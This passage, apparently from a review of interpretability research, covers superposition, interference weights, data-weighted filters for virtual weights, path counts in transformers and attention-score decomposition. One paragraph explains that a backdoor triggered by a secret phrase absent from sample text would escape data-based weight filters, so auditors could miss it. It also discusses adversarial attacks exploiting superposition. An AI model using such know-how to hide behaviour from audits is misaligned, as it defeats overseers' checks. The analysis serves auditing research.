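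Some weights can't be divided into a real part and an interfering part. Suppose a network has to double two features, a and b, which are never active together, and has one dimension to store them in. It can store a − b, with positive values representing a and negative values representing b. A single weight of 2 turns this into 2a − 2b. Applying one ReLU to this value and another to its negative recovers 2a or 2b, depending on which feature is active. In an expanded network, each feature would need its own weight of 2. The compressed network uses one weight of 2 for both, rather than a weight of 4, their sum.

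This is a problem for methods that treat a network's weights as a sum of separate parts. When features share weights only partly, it is less natural to regard a shared weight as one meaningful unit. Olah and colleagues note that this interpretation would be tempting here because the weight is shared perfectly.

### How much of it is unavoidable

The ideal table for copying n features has rank n, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Any table that passes through d dimensions has rank at most d. Shi and colleagues explain that the squared differences between the two tables' entries must therefore add up to at least n − d, even if training chooses the reading and writing vectors separately.

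For the pentagon this minimum is 3, and we can reach it by multiplying the table by 0.4. But this reduces the wanted weights to 0.4 and the largest unwanted ones to −0.324, which is still 81% of the size of the wanted weights. Some interference is therefore unavoidable if a network has to keep all its features separate. But if many features all feed into a few later ones, the ideal table may have a low enough rank to pass through without interference.

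Halving the typical interference requires a residual stream with four times as many dimensions. The width needed also depends on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 theorem about reading back any k active features with one fixed linear map and a fixed maximum error. The number of dimensions this requires grows almost as fast as k², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A method that searches for the best sparse explanation of each input needs dimensions only in proportion to k, again with a logarithmic factor. Transformer components read with inner products, so the k² result is probably more relevant to them.

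Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that computes whether both features in each possible pair are active. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, rather than using the obvious design of one neuron per pair. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether features A and B are both active, we average the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

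Other features interfere with this average. Suppose 50 neurons are connected to both A and B, and two of those are also connected to C. If A and C are active but B is not, those two neurons fire and the average is 2/50 = 0.04 instead of 0. A threshold at ½ still gives the right answer.

Hänni and colleagues proved that this works with few neurons when the features are either on or off and only a fixed number are on at once. For n features and a maximum error of ε, a width of about (log n)⁸/ε² is enough if each input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition too, a width of about √n/ε² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. They extended the idea to deep networks by adding layers that correct errors before they accumulate. The guarantee for deep networks covers all but a tiny fraction of the allowed inputs.

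These formulas describe growth for very large n and can be impractical at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. The obvious design would need about 500 billion neurons, so the saving is only about twentyfold before counting the unknown constant and the factor 1/ε².

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit in the other direction. They consider a fixed architecture that can compute any list of M such pairs, in any order, depending on its parameters. There are M! ways to order the outputs, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(M!) bits, or roughly M log₂ M. For a million outputs, log₂(M!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a square matrix would need about 1,500 rows and columns to hold them.

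In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least about √(M log M) neurons to compute M features. A network with w neurons can therefore compute at most about w²/log w features, although it could store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit and makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies its size by about v × 2ᵛ, which is about 21 million for v = 20.

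Their lower limit applies to an architecture that must handle every list, so it doesn't set a minimum size for a particular trained network. It is also consistent with Hänni and colleagues' smaller networks, which do one fixed task.

The theorems show that a network can give correct answers despite interference. In both designs, the weights still contain unwanted connections, but thresholds stop them from affecting the answers.

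It is less certain that training produces such designs. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. The first seemed to show the network computing more functions than it had neurons. A follow-up found that the network's advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs and disappeared when the mixing was removed. In later experiments without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the training penalised large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether a network computes in superposition.

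In a related result, Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear map can read out the answer for every pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights. *Compressed Computation (2025)* describes a similar effect in a toy model trained on this task, where freezing the first layer at random values still led to similar readout weights. These results are a warning for anyone reading weights or activations, because a property can be readable from a network's activations even if training never produced it and the rest of the network never uses it.

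### Whether interference matters for safety

Olah and colleagues suggest that whether interference weights matter depends on what we want to know. These weights are a real part of the network's calculation, so they may matter to someone defending it against attack. But they are essentially noise and do not help training. The researchers therefore think that people studying alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, can probably ignore them. They are not fully convinced, and say that explaining a whole model from its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored.

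The main reason for doubt is a possible link to adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. Interference from different features partly cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose features that all shift a reading in the same direction. In the earlier example with a million random directions, 100 active features typically shift a reading by 0.16, but the 100 features that overlap most with the reading vector would shift it by about 6.2.

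Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy models by allowing changes up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Geometry may explain this. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, a change of length η can shift a feature's reading by at most η without superposition. With n features spread evenly over d dimensions, it can shift the reading by η√(n/d), so the squared error grows in proportion to n/d.

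In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They varied superposition in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions by changing how often features were active. More superposition usually made the models more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

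Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. They couldn't measure or control its superposition, so they measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations instead. Versions trained to resist attacks were easier to reconstruct, which fits with less superposition but could have other causes. Shi and colleagues also point to a 2025 study that estimated the number of features differently and found that the number sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

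Stevinson and colleagues make a more limited claim, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause. In small networks with a narrow middle layer, they calculated the most effective attack from the weights alone. Attacks found by a standard search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated one (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97). When the middle layer had a dimension for every class, the classes' vectors were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

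They then trained image classifiers on ten classes, with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between class vectors correlated at 0.89 with an attack's effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But as Shi and colleagues note, the classifiers were about equally easy to attack at every width. Interference can explain how attacks work in the narrowest networks, but something else must cause much of the vulnerability in the wider ones.

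These experiments measured reconstruction errors and misclassified images, so they don't show that interference could change a language model's goals. They do show a problem with leaving interference weights out of an explanation. The loss definition counts a weight as interference if it doesn't help on the training data, but an attacker can choose inputs unlike that data. An explanation without those weights may describe the network's usual behaviour well, but it no longer holds for every input, and the main reason for reading the weights was to get an explanation that does.

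## Telling real connections from interference

An explanation can leave out interference weights only if someone can identify them. The most direct way would be to remove each weight in turn and check the loss, but a transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs of features to test, and Olah and colleagues worry that large models will eventually need billions of features. Researchers have therefore looked for filters that need less computation.

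### Keeping the largest weights

The simplest filter is to keep the largest virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in their 18-layer model on a feature that raises the probability of game names. Its strongest connections included another feature of the same kind and one for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others had no clear link to games.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how many connections the model ever uses. They ran the model on about 150 million tokens and recorded which connected pairs were ever active together, for a set of 1,000 features. Most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together, and so did a significant share of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile. Large negative weights often went unused too, but that is less surprising, because a strong negative weight may be what keeps the second feature off. The researchers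 don't treat these results as proof of interference, since other text might use those connections.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a stricter cutoff, keeping a connection between two features only if its weight was at least three standard deviations above average. If chance connections follow a bell curve, about one in 740 passes this test, so a feature would keep about 22 chance connections to each earlier layer of 16,000 features. This helps explain why they still had to run the model to check their descriptions. Only 25% of the features in Llama-3.2-1B had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in GPT-2 Small.

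### Weighting connections by how much the model uses them

Ameisen and colleagues got better results by combining each virtual weight with measurements of when the two features are active. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average amount that a source feature adds to a target feature, counting only tokens where the target is active:

ERA = V × E[s · 1(t > 0)]

Here V is the virtual weight, s and t are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over all tokens in a sample of text. The factor 1(t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise.

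Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues preferred a version that counts tokens more if the target is strongly active on them. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × E[s · t] / E[t]

Suppose a target feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, at strength 4 on five of them and at strength 1 on the other five. Five source features connect to it:

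| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | At strength 4 on 100 tokens where other features keep the target off | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | At strength 2 on the five tokens where the target is at 4 | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | At strength 2 on the five tokens where the target is at 1 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | At strength 20 on all 1,000 tokens | 0.004 | 0.40 |
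| E | −0.5 | At strength 4 on 100 tokens where only E keeps the target off | 0 | 0 |

For B, the sum of s over tokens where the target is active, divided by the total of 1,000 tokens, is 5 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.01, so ERA is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The average of s · t is 5 × 2 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04 and the average of t is 0.025, so TWERA is 0.2 × 0.04 / 0.025 = 0.32.

As intended, both scores drop A, which has the largest positive weight but never contributes to the target's activity. But they rank D first, although its weight is a tenth of B's. D adds the same 0.4 on every token, so it can't explain why the target is active on those ten tokens. Both scores also give E zero, although without E the target would be active on another 100 tokens.

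Ameisen and colleagues report both faults in practice. When they sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense, and the two game-related features stayed near the top. But many extremely small virtual weights also got high scores, so the activity measurements were changing the ranking by much more than just removing large interference weights. They also say that TWERA handles inhibition badly. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the ranking depends on which text the researcher uses.

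Olah and colleagues compared these scores in one of their toy models, where they could remove every weight in turn. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then tried to pick out the real weights by raw size, ERA, TWERA, and how often both features were active. The scores looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the total benefit the chosen weights captured, rather than how many of the real weights they included, because missing a real weight matters little if it hardly affects the loss.

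### Studying only addition

Researchers can also reduce interference by studying fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models all 10,000 problems of the form "a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. They read the unadjusted virtual weights between these features, and most of the connections made sense.

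The resulting circuit is a general version of the one for 36 + 59. Some features detect a property of one number, such as ending in 6 or being roughly 30. They connect to "lookup table" features, which detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These connect to features for a property of the sum, such as ending in 5. Features at every stage also directly raise the probability of matching answers. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the model's last layers.

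The model needs the lookup table features as an intermediate step because no feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's reading is a contribution from the first number, plus one from the second, plus a constant. The readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the readings for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions appear in both. If the readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well.

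Restricting the domain works partly because it leaves fewer features, which produce fewer chance connections. In the last section's example, a million features produced about 1,400 chance connections as strong as the real ones, but 2,931 features would produce only about four. Features that respond to the same kind of prompt are also more likely to be active together, so more of the connections between them have an effect.

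The circuit is limited to addition, and the same features may have other connections that matter on other tasks. Ameisen and colleagues also had to run the model on 10,000 problems to choose the features. The weights they read leave out influence through attention, which brings the two numbers to the position where the model computes the answer.

### Scoring the weights of a one-layer transformer

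In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a real language model small enough for them to test individual weights. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and 2.9 million parameters. Because it has no normalization, its virtual weights are exact. The researchers replaced the MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder and added the transcoder's error back separately.

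They then multiplied out all the connections between interpretable units. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary and the 1,024 positions in the text. The outputs are the logits of the same 4,096 tokens.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
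| Input to logits, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to features, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores between pairs of inputs | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters they come from. Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights, which they call effectiveness and helpfulness.

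Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without the weight, whether for better or worse. Turner and colleagues use the Fisher metric, which approximates the difference between two probability distributions when the difference is small. For a weight w that feeds a single token's logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose a source is active at strength 1 on one token in a hundred. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.000008. The second weight is twice as large but has about 600 times less effect, because other parts of the model have already made its token very unlikely.

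For a weight that feeds a target feature, Turner and colleagues calculate what the target's activation would be without that weight, including whether the target would switch on or off. A source like E in the earlier example therefore gets a high score if switching the target on would change the predictions.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is positive for weights that improve predictions and negative for harmful ones. For a weight that feeds a single logit, it is

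helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(the token comes next)]

If p is 0.5 and s × w is 1, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.62 when the token comes next and lowers it by about 0.38 when it doesn't. If the token comes next half the time, the weight's average helpfulness is about 0.12.

Calculating effectiveness took little enough compute that Turner and colleagues did it for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps on average. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, which they ran on a billion tokens.

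### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a chemical that carries signals from nerves to muscles. The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN", but no single route through the model gives "E" the highest score. The direct route from the input scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads "ely", and the MLP "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

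The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Tokens and logits have obvious meanings, so a badly trained transcoder cannot explain this result.

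The weight from "IN" to "utions" has an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised word endings that could plausibly come next. Raw size separates these weights poorly because a typical virtual weight from "IN" is a third as large as the largest. Effectiveness separates them much better, with a typical value 10,000 times lower than the highest.

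The largest raw weights are sometimes real connections. For example, one transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters. Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead hardly changes the result.

Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't always separate real connections from interference either. One feature responds to word endings in European languages, mainly French, but its largest raw weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights still rank among its most effective.

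A third feature is active on line breaks inside blocks of program code. Its raw weights misleadingly suggest that it depends on how far into the text the line break occurs, because its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The feature also receives position information through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Their sum is nearly constant and is at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

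The feature's most effective inputs are negative weights from spaces and other whitespace. When the earlier text contains code, such as the word "public", attention delivers a similar signal to both line breaks and other whitespace. The negative weights keep the feature off for the other whitespace, so it is active only on line breaks. ERA and TWERA would tend to miss this mechanism because it works by inhibition.

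### How many weights matter

To check whether these examples are typical, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but only helpful ones remained at the top. Within each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

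They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Training lowered the model's loss by about 4.9 nats from that of uniform guessing, so removing 85% of the weights undoes about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead hurt performance far more at every level of pruning. But even the smallest of these pruned models has 17 times as many weights as the original transformer. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original transformer has, performance collapsed.

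Turner and colleagues also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the helpful weights contributed very little, and they estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of all weights, or about 8 million, would keep 90% of the total benefit. That is nearly three times the original number of parameters. Keeping 99% of the benefit would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million.

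The 2.43% estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing most of them together could have a very different effect, so a model that kept only 2.43% of its weights might not work. The estimate also depends on the largest values in the sample, because 2.43% of 7,765 is only about 190 weights.

### Whether a better filter would help

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filters would help little. If nearly half of the weights help at least slightly, even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions to read. They think the main problem is now the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The same computation can need far more connections in one basis than in another.

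For example, suppose any of 100 tokens that start a word can follow any of 100 tokens that end one. Connecting tokens directly to logits takes 10,000 weights, all of which help. With an extra unit for "a word has just ended", 200 weights are enough.

Nobody has found such a basis for this model. Several of its transcoder's features mix meanings, and its attention heads probably do too, so some improvement seems likely. But some of the density may be real, because which token tends to follow which is partly a long list of separate facts that no choice of units can shorten. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts, offers another kind of unit, but Shi and colleagues point out that no test has checked whether it separates real connections from a known amount of interference.

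Longer training might also have reduced the overlap in size between the model's real and interfering weights. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, after about 98 million tokens. In the toy model by Olah and colleagues, the two kinds of weight stopped overlapping when training continued to convergence.

Other evidence suggests that filters can still improve. Removing weights one at a time misses joint effects. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may do no harm, but removing both does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, avoid this problem by learning a ranking of all the weights together. At each training step they pick a random number k, keep roughly the k highest-ranked weights, shrink the others towards zero, and adjust the ranking to lower the loss. Because k keeps changing, the single ranking they learn works for any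 number of weights.

They tested the method on the second toy model from Olah and colleagues. To reproduce its behaviour reliably, they had to freeze the network's first matrix at random values. The learned ranking found the real connections far better than raw size, ERA, TWERA or shared activity did. Removing the right weights even lowered the network's loss below that of the complete network, so interference was making its predictions worse and the filter removed some of it.

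This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' view of their transformer. The toy network had to imitate a table with only about 200 real connections, so a short description was certain to exist and a better filter could find it. In a language model, the filter can only select from the connections that the basis provides.

Compute is a more basic problem in larger models. Turner and colleagues say that neither of their measurements scales well to the largest models, except for weights that feed the logits directly. In their transformer, effectiveness gave results quite similar to a modified version of ERA, so scores of that kind, which take little compute, may remain the practical choice despite their faults.

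### Why the filters need data

All the filters that worked well in these studies use data. ERA, TWERA and effectiveness multiply each weight by an average over text. Helpfulness also requires the actual next token, as does any ranking trained to lower a language model's loss. For the addition circuit, researchers used prompts to choose the features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues came closest to a filter based on weights alone, but they too ran the model to discard false results.

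The filtered weights therefore describe only the connections that matter on the sampled text, so an explanation built from them may not hold for other inputs. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave after a secret phrase. If the phrase never appears in the sample, the features that detect it are never active. ERA, TWERA and effectiveness then give all of those features' outgoing connections a score of zero. The filter discards these connections along with the interference, so an auditor searching the filtered weights for hidden behaviour would miss the connections that produce it.

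Recent work on image models seems at first to avoid this. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers and connected the features into "global concept circuits". They describe these circuits as input-invariant and say that they can be read directly from learned weights. The starting point is indeed the same virtual weight that Ameisen and colleagues use. But Chen and colleagues found that large weights often joined features that were rarely active together, so they multiplied each weight by the share of the data on which both features were active:

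adjusted weight = V × E[1(s > 0) · 1(t > 0)]

This is similar to ERA but simpler, because it ignores how strongly the features are active. In the earlier example, the always-active source D would rank below B and C, with an adjusted weight of 0.0002 against their 0.001. The inhibiting source E would still get zero. The adjusted circuit depends on the images used to count shared activity. Chen and colleagues also run the model on images of a single class, such as cats, to choose where to start drawing that class's part of the circuit.

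They tested the circuits on 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class they took the ten concepts with the highest weights, fixed each at its average activation, and measured how often the model still classified the images correctly:

| Concepts fixed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
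| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by shared activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by adjusted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Combining weights with activity clearly worked better than either alone for CLIP and the supervised model. The result for DINO is less convincing, because its adjusted weights beat raw weights by only 0.05, less than the 0.06 change in accuracy from fixing random concepts in CLIP. Raw weights were still of some use in all three models, since the concepts they picked out were more important than those chosen by chance.

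But this experiment fixes a concept at its average, which changes everything the concept feeds into. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the concept matters to the class, but doesn't show that any particular connection in the circuit is real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global circuits don't fully capture causal relations.

They also use the circuits to look for spurious correlations, misleading cues that a model has learned to rely on. For each class, they search for concepts that have a high weight to the class but are rarely active on images of it. In the supervised model, this search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

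A large weight between features that are rarely active together is also the usual sign of interference. The adjustment should remove many such weights because it counts shared activity across the whole dataset, not just one class, but some interference could remain. The link from graffiti to freight cars and the link from "IN" to "utions" both have a high weight and little shared activity, but the first affects the model's answers and the second is noise. Chen and colleagues trusted their two examples partly because earlier research had found the same misleading cues in the same classes.

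## How the number of paths grows with depth

The filters in the last section rank single connections. In a deep network, an early component can also affect the output through any chain of later components, and an explanation has to account for those chains too. A path is one route from input to output. The one-layer transformer had few kinds of path, but the number grows exponentially with depth.

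### Expanding a transformer into paths

Elhage and colleagues showed how to separate the paths in a transformer that has only attention heads. As in the one-layer model, each head is a linear map if we hold its attention pattern fixed. (In a real model we would also have to freeze the normalization divisors.) If the first layer has one head, H, and the second has one head, G, the two layers together compute

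(I + G)(I + H) = I + H + G + GH

where I is the identity map, which leaves the stream unchanged. Each term on the right is a path. The term I skips both heads, H and G each use one head, and GH goes through H and then G.

At each layer, a path can go through any one of the h heads or skip the layer, so L layers have (h + 1)^L paths. Two layers of 12 heads have 13² = 169 paths: one that skips both layers, 24 that use one head and 144 that use two. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so even without its MLPs it would have 13¹² (about 2.3 × 10¹³) paths, which would take about 740,000 years to read at one per second.

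A path through two heads behaves like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this.

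Most paths are long. In the 12-layer example, more than three quarters of paths use 11 or 12 heads, and only 9,649 use two or fewer. If long paths contributed little, we could ignore nearly all the paths.

Elhage and colleagues tested this without listing the paths. They held the attention patterns fixed and ran the model, saving each head's output instead of adding it to the stream, so that only the direct path remained. In the next run they added those saved outputs, which brought in the paths that use one head. Each further run allowed paths through one more head, and the change in loss showed how much the added paths mattered.

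In their two-layer model, paths through two heads made little difference. They suspected that such paths matter more in larger models. The test also ignores how heads change each other's attention patterns, a mechanism that induction heads depend on.

### Adding up paths without listing them

If a network is linear, we can calculate the total effect over all its paths cheaply, however many there are. Let A be a matrix of direct effects, where the entry in row i and column j is the effect of component j on component i. Then A² contains the effects along all two-step paths, A³ those along all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

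B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose node 1 feeds node 2 with weight 2 and node 3 with weight 1, and node 2 feeds node 3 with weight 3. There are no paths of three or more steps, so the series stops at A²:

| Effect | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 on node 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Node 2 on node 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Node 1 on node 3 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 7 |

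Inverting I − A gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (7, 3, 1). Subtracting I leaves the same three totals.

In bigger networks, finding the total effect by working through the nodes in order takes far less work than adding up every path. If 50 nodes stand in a row and each feeds all the later ones, there are 2⁴⁸ paths from the first node to the last, or about 281 trillion. But there are only 1,225 connections, and working through the nodes in order takes one multiplication per connection.

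The total leaves out most of what we need for an explanation. In the three-node example, the total of 7 could come from one strong path or from many weak ones. If the direct weight from node 1 to node 3 were −6 instead of 1, the total would be 0 and node 1 would seem irrelevant to node 3, even though it affects node 3 strongly along two paths that cancel. Listing and understanding the paths is therefore harder than adding them up.

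Ameisen and colleagues use the matrix series to decide what to keep in an attribution graph, their explanation of a model's output on one prompt. The graph's nodes include the transcoder features active on that prompt, and its edges are the direct effects between them. Before applying the series, they take the absolute value of each effect and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. This prevents routes from cancelling, but the result measures only how strongly one node influences another, not whether it raises or lowers the other node's value.

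Each edge in the graph also adds up all of the many paths through attention heads from one feature to the other. So even a graph with few steps may not show which heads contributed to each edge.

The full graph can have millions of edges for a short prompt. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the researchers compared several levels of pruning. Completeness measures how much of the influence comes from parts of the graph that remain, rather than from transcoder errors or discarded nodes:

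| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

### Paths through nonlinear layers

The matrix series works because effects along a path multiply and effects of different paths add. With a nonlinear function between layers, neither rule holds in general. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and two paths deliver a = 1 and b = 1. The output is 1. Removing either path lowers it to 0, so each path seems responsible for the whole output. The two effects add up to 2, but removing both paths lowers the output by only 1.

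If a path can also go through each layer's MLP or skip it, GPT-2 Small has 26¹² paths, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. But the model's output is no longer the sum of these paths, so even a complete list of what each path does alone would leave out how they interact.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, measure the effect of one route at a time. They remove the first component's output from the second component's input and recalculate the second component's output. Then they pass only the resulting change to the third component, and so on up to the logits. All other routes keep their original values. More common methods change a single connection and let the effects spread, which combines the effects of all the routes that share it.

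They couldn't test every route, so they searched backwards from the logits and extended a partial route only if its effect was above a threshold. This assumes that a complete route never matters more than the part of it already found, which can be false when routes cancel. If two inputs to a component contribute +5 and −5, the partial route that starts at that component has no effect, so the search discards the routes through both inputs.

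Brunello and colleagues tested the method on sentences where the model must work out which person receives an object. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 97.5% of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers found by hand, but only 47.6% of the connections. On a public benchmark, its best version matched the leading method on GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02 between the circuit's behaviour and the model's. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, the distance was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for a random circuit and 0.01 for the best method. The researchers think their search covered too few of the larger model's paths.

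### Why polynomial layers do not escape

A stack of bilinear layers has no switches, and we can write its output as a single formula. But that formula soon becomes too long to read. Take one input x and a layer that outputs x + x², where the x comes from the residual stream. Applying the same layer again gives

(x + x²) + (x + x²)² = x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴

Each layer doubles the highest power, so L layers reach degree 2^L, or 4,096 for 12 layers. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general rule that a network with L layers has degree K^(L−1) if its activation functions are polynomials of degree K and its last layer has no activation function.

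The number of coefficients grows faster still. For a network with ten inputs, no biases and no residual stream, each output has:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 55 |
| 2 | 4 | 715 |
| 3 | 8 | 24,310 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,042,975 |

Polynomial attention makes this worse. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a version of degree 5, so an attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP multiplies the degree by ten. Twelve such pairs would reach degree 10¹².

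The eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues used to read bilinear layers apply to a table of pairs, so they explain one layer at a time. Reading a deep network this way still means following its features from layer to layer. As with the matrix series, some questions take less computation to answer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the tensor for a whole network decomposes into a tree of much smaller tensors, one for each layer, so comparing two networks doesn't require writing out the full formula. But the resulting similarity score, like a total effect, doesn't explain how either network works.

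### Where attention patterns come from

The path counts so far assume fixed attention patterns, but real patterns change with the text. Each path's contribution is a matrix product, fixed by the weights, multiplied by the attention that each head gives along the path. If two heads give 0.5 and 0.4 of their attention to the relevant positions, the path through both has a factor of 0.2. On another text the factor could be close to zero, so the weights alone don't determine how much a path contributes.

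To explain a pattern, we have to explain the attention scores behind it. A head's score for a pair of positions is

x_q · (W_QK x_k)

where x_q is the stream at the position that is attending (the query side), x_k is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key side), and W_QK is a fixed matrix. If 100 features are active on each side, the score is a sum of 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. This is for one head and one pair of positions.

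A table of feature pairs is larger when it isn't limited to a particular text, because any feature might be active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates how strongly every pair of features matches at each attention head. With 16,000 features, the table would have 256 million entries per head.

We can also expand attention scores into paths. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, the stream that a second-layer head reads has 13 parts on both the query side and the key side, so the head's score has 169 terms. For a head in the twelfth layer, the score would have about 3.2 × 10²⁴ terms. An induction head needs only one of the 169, the term that matches the current token against what a previous-token head wrote at an earlier position. The right term is hard to find when nobody knows the mechanism in advance.

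### Explaining "Aunt Sally"

Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed could not show how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the earlier mention of "Sally" when a text repeated the word "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explained this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

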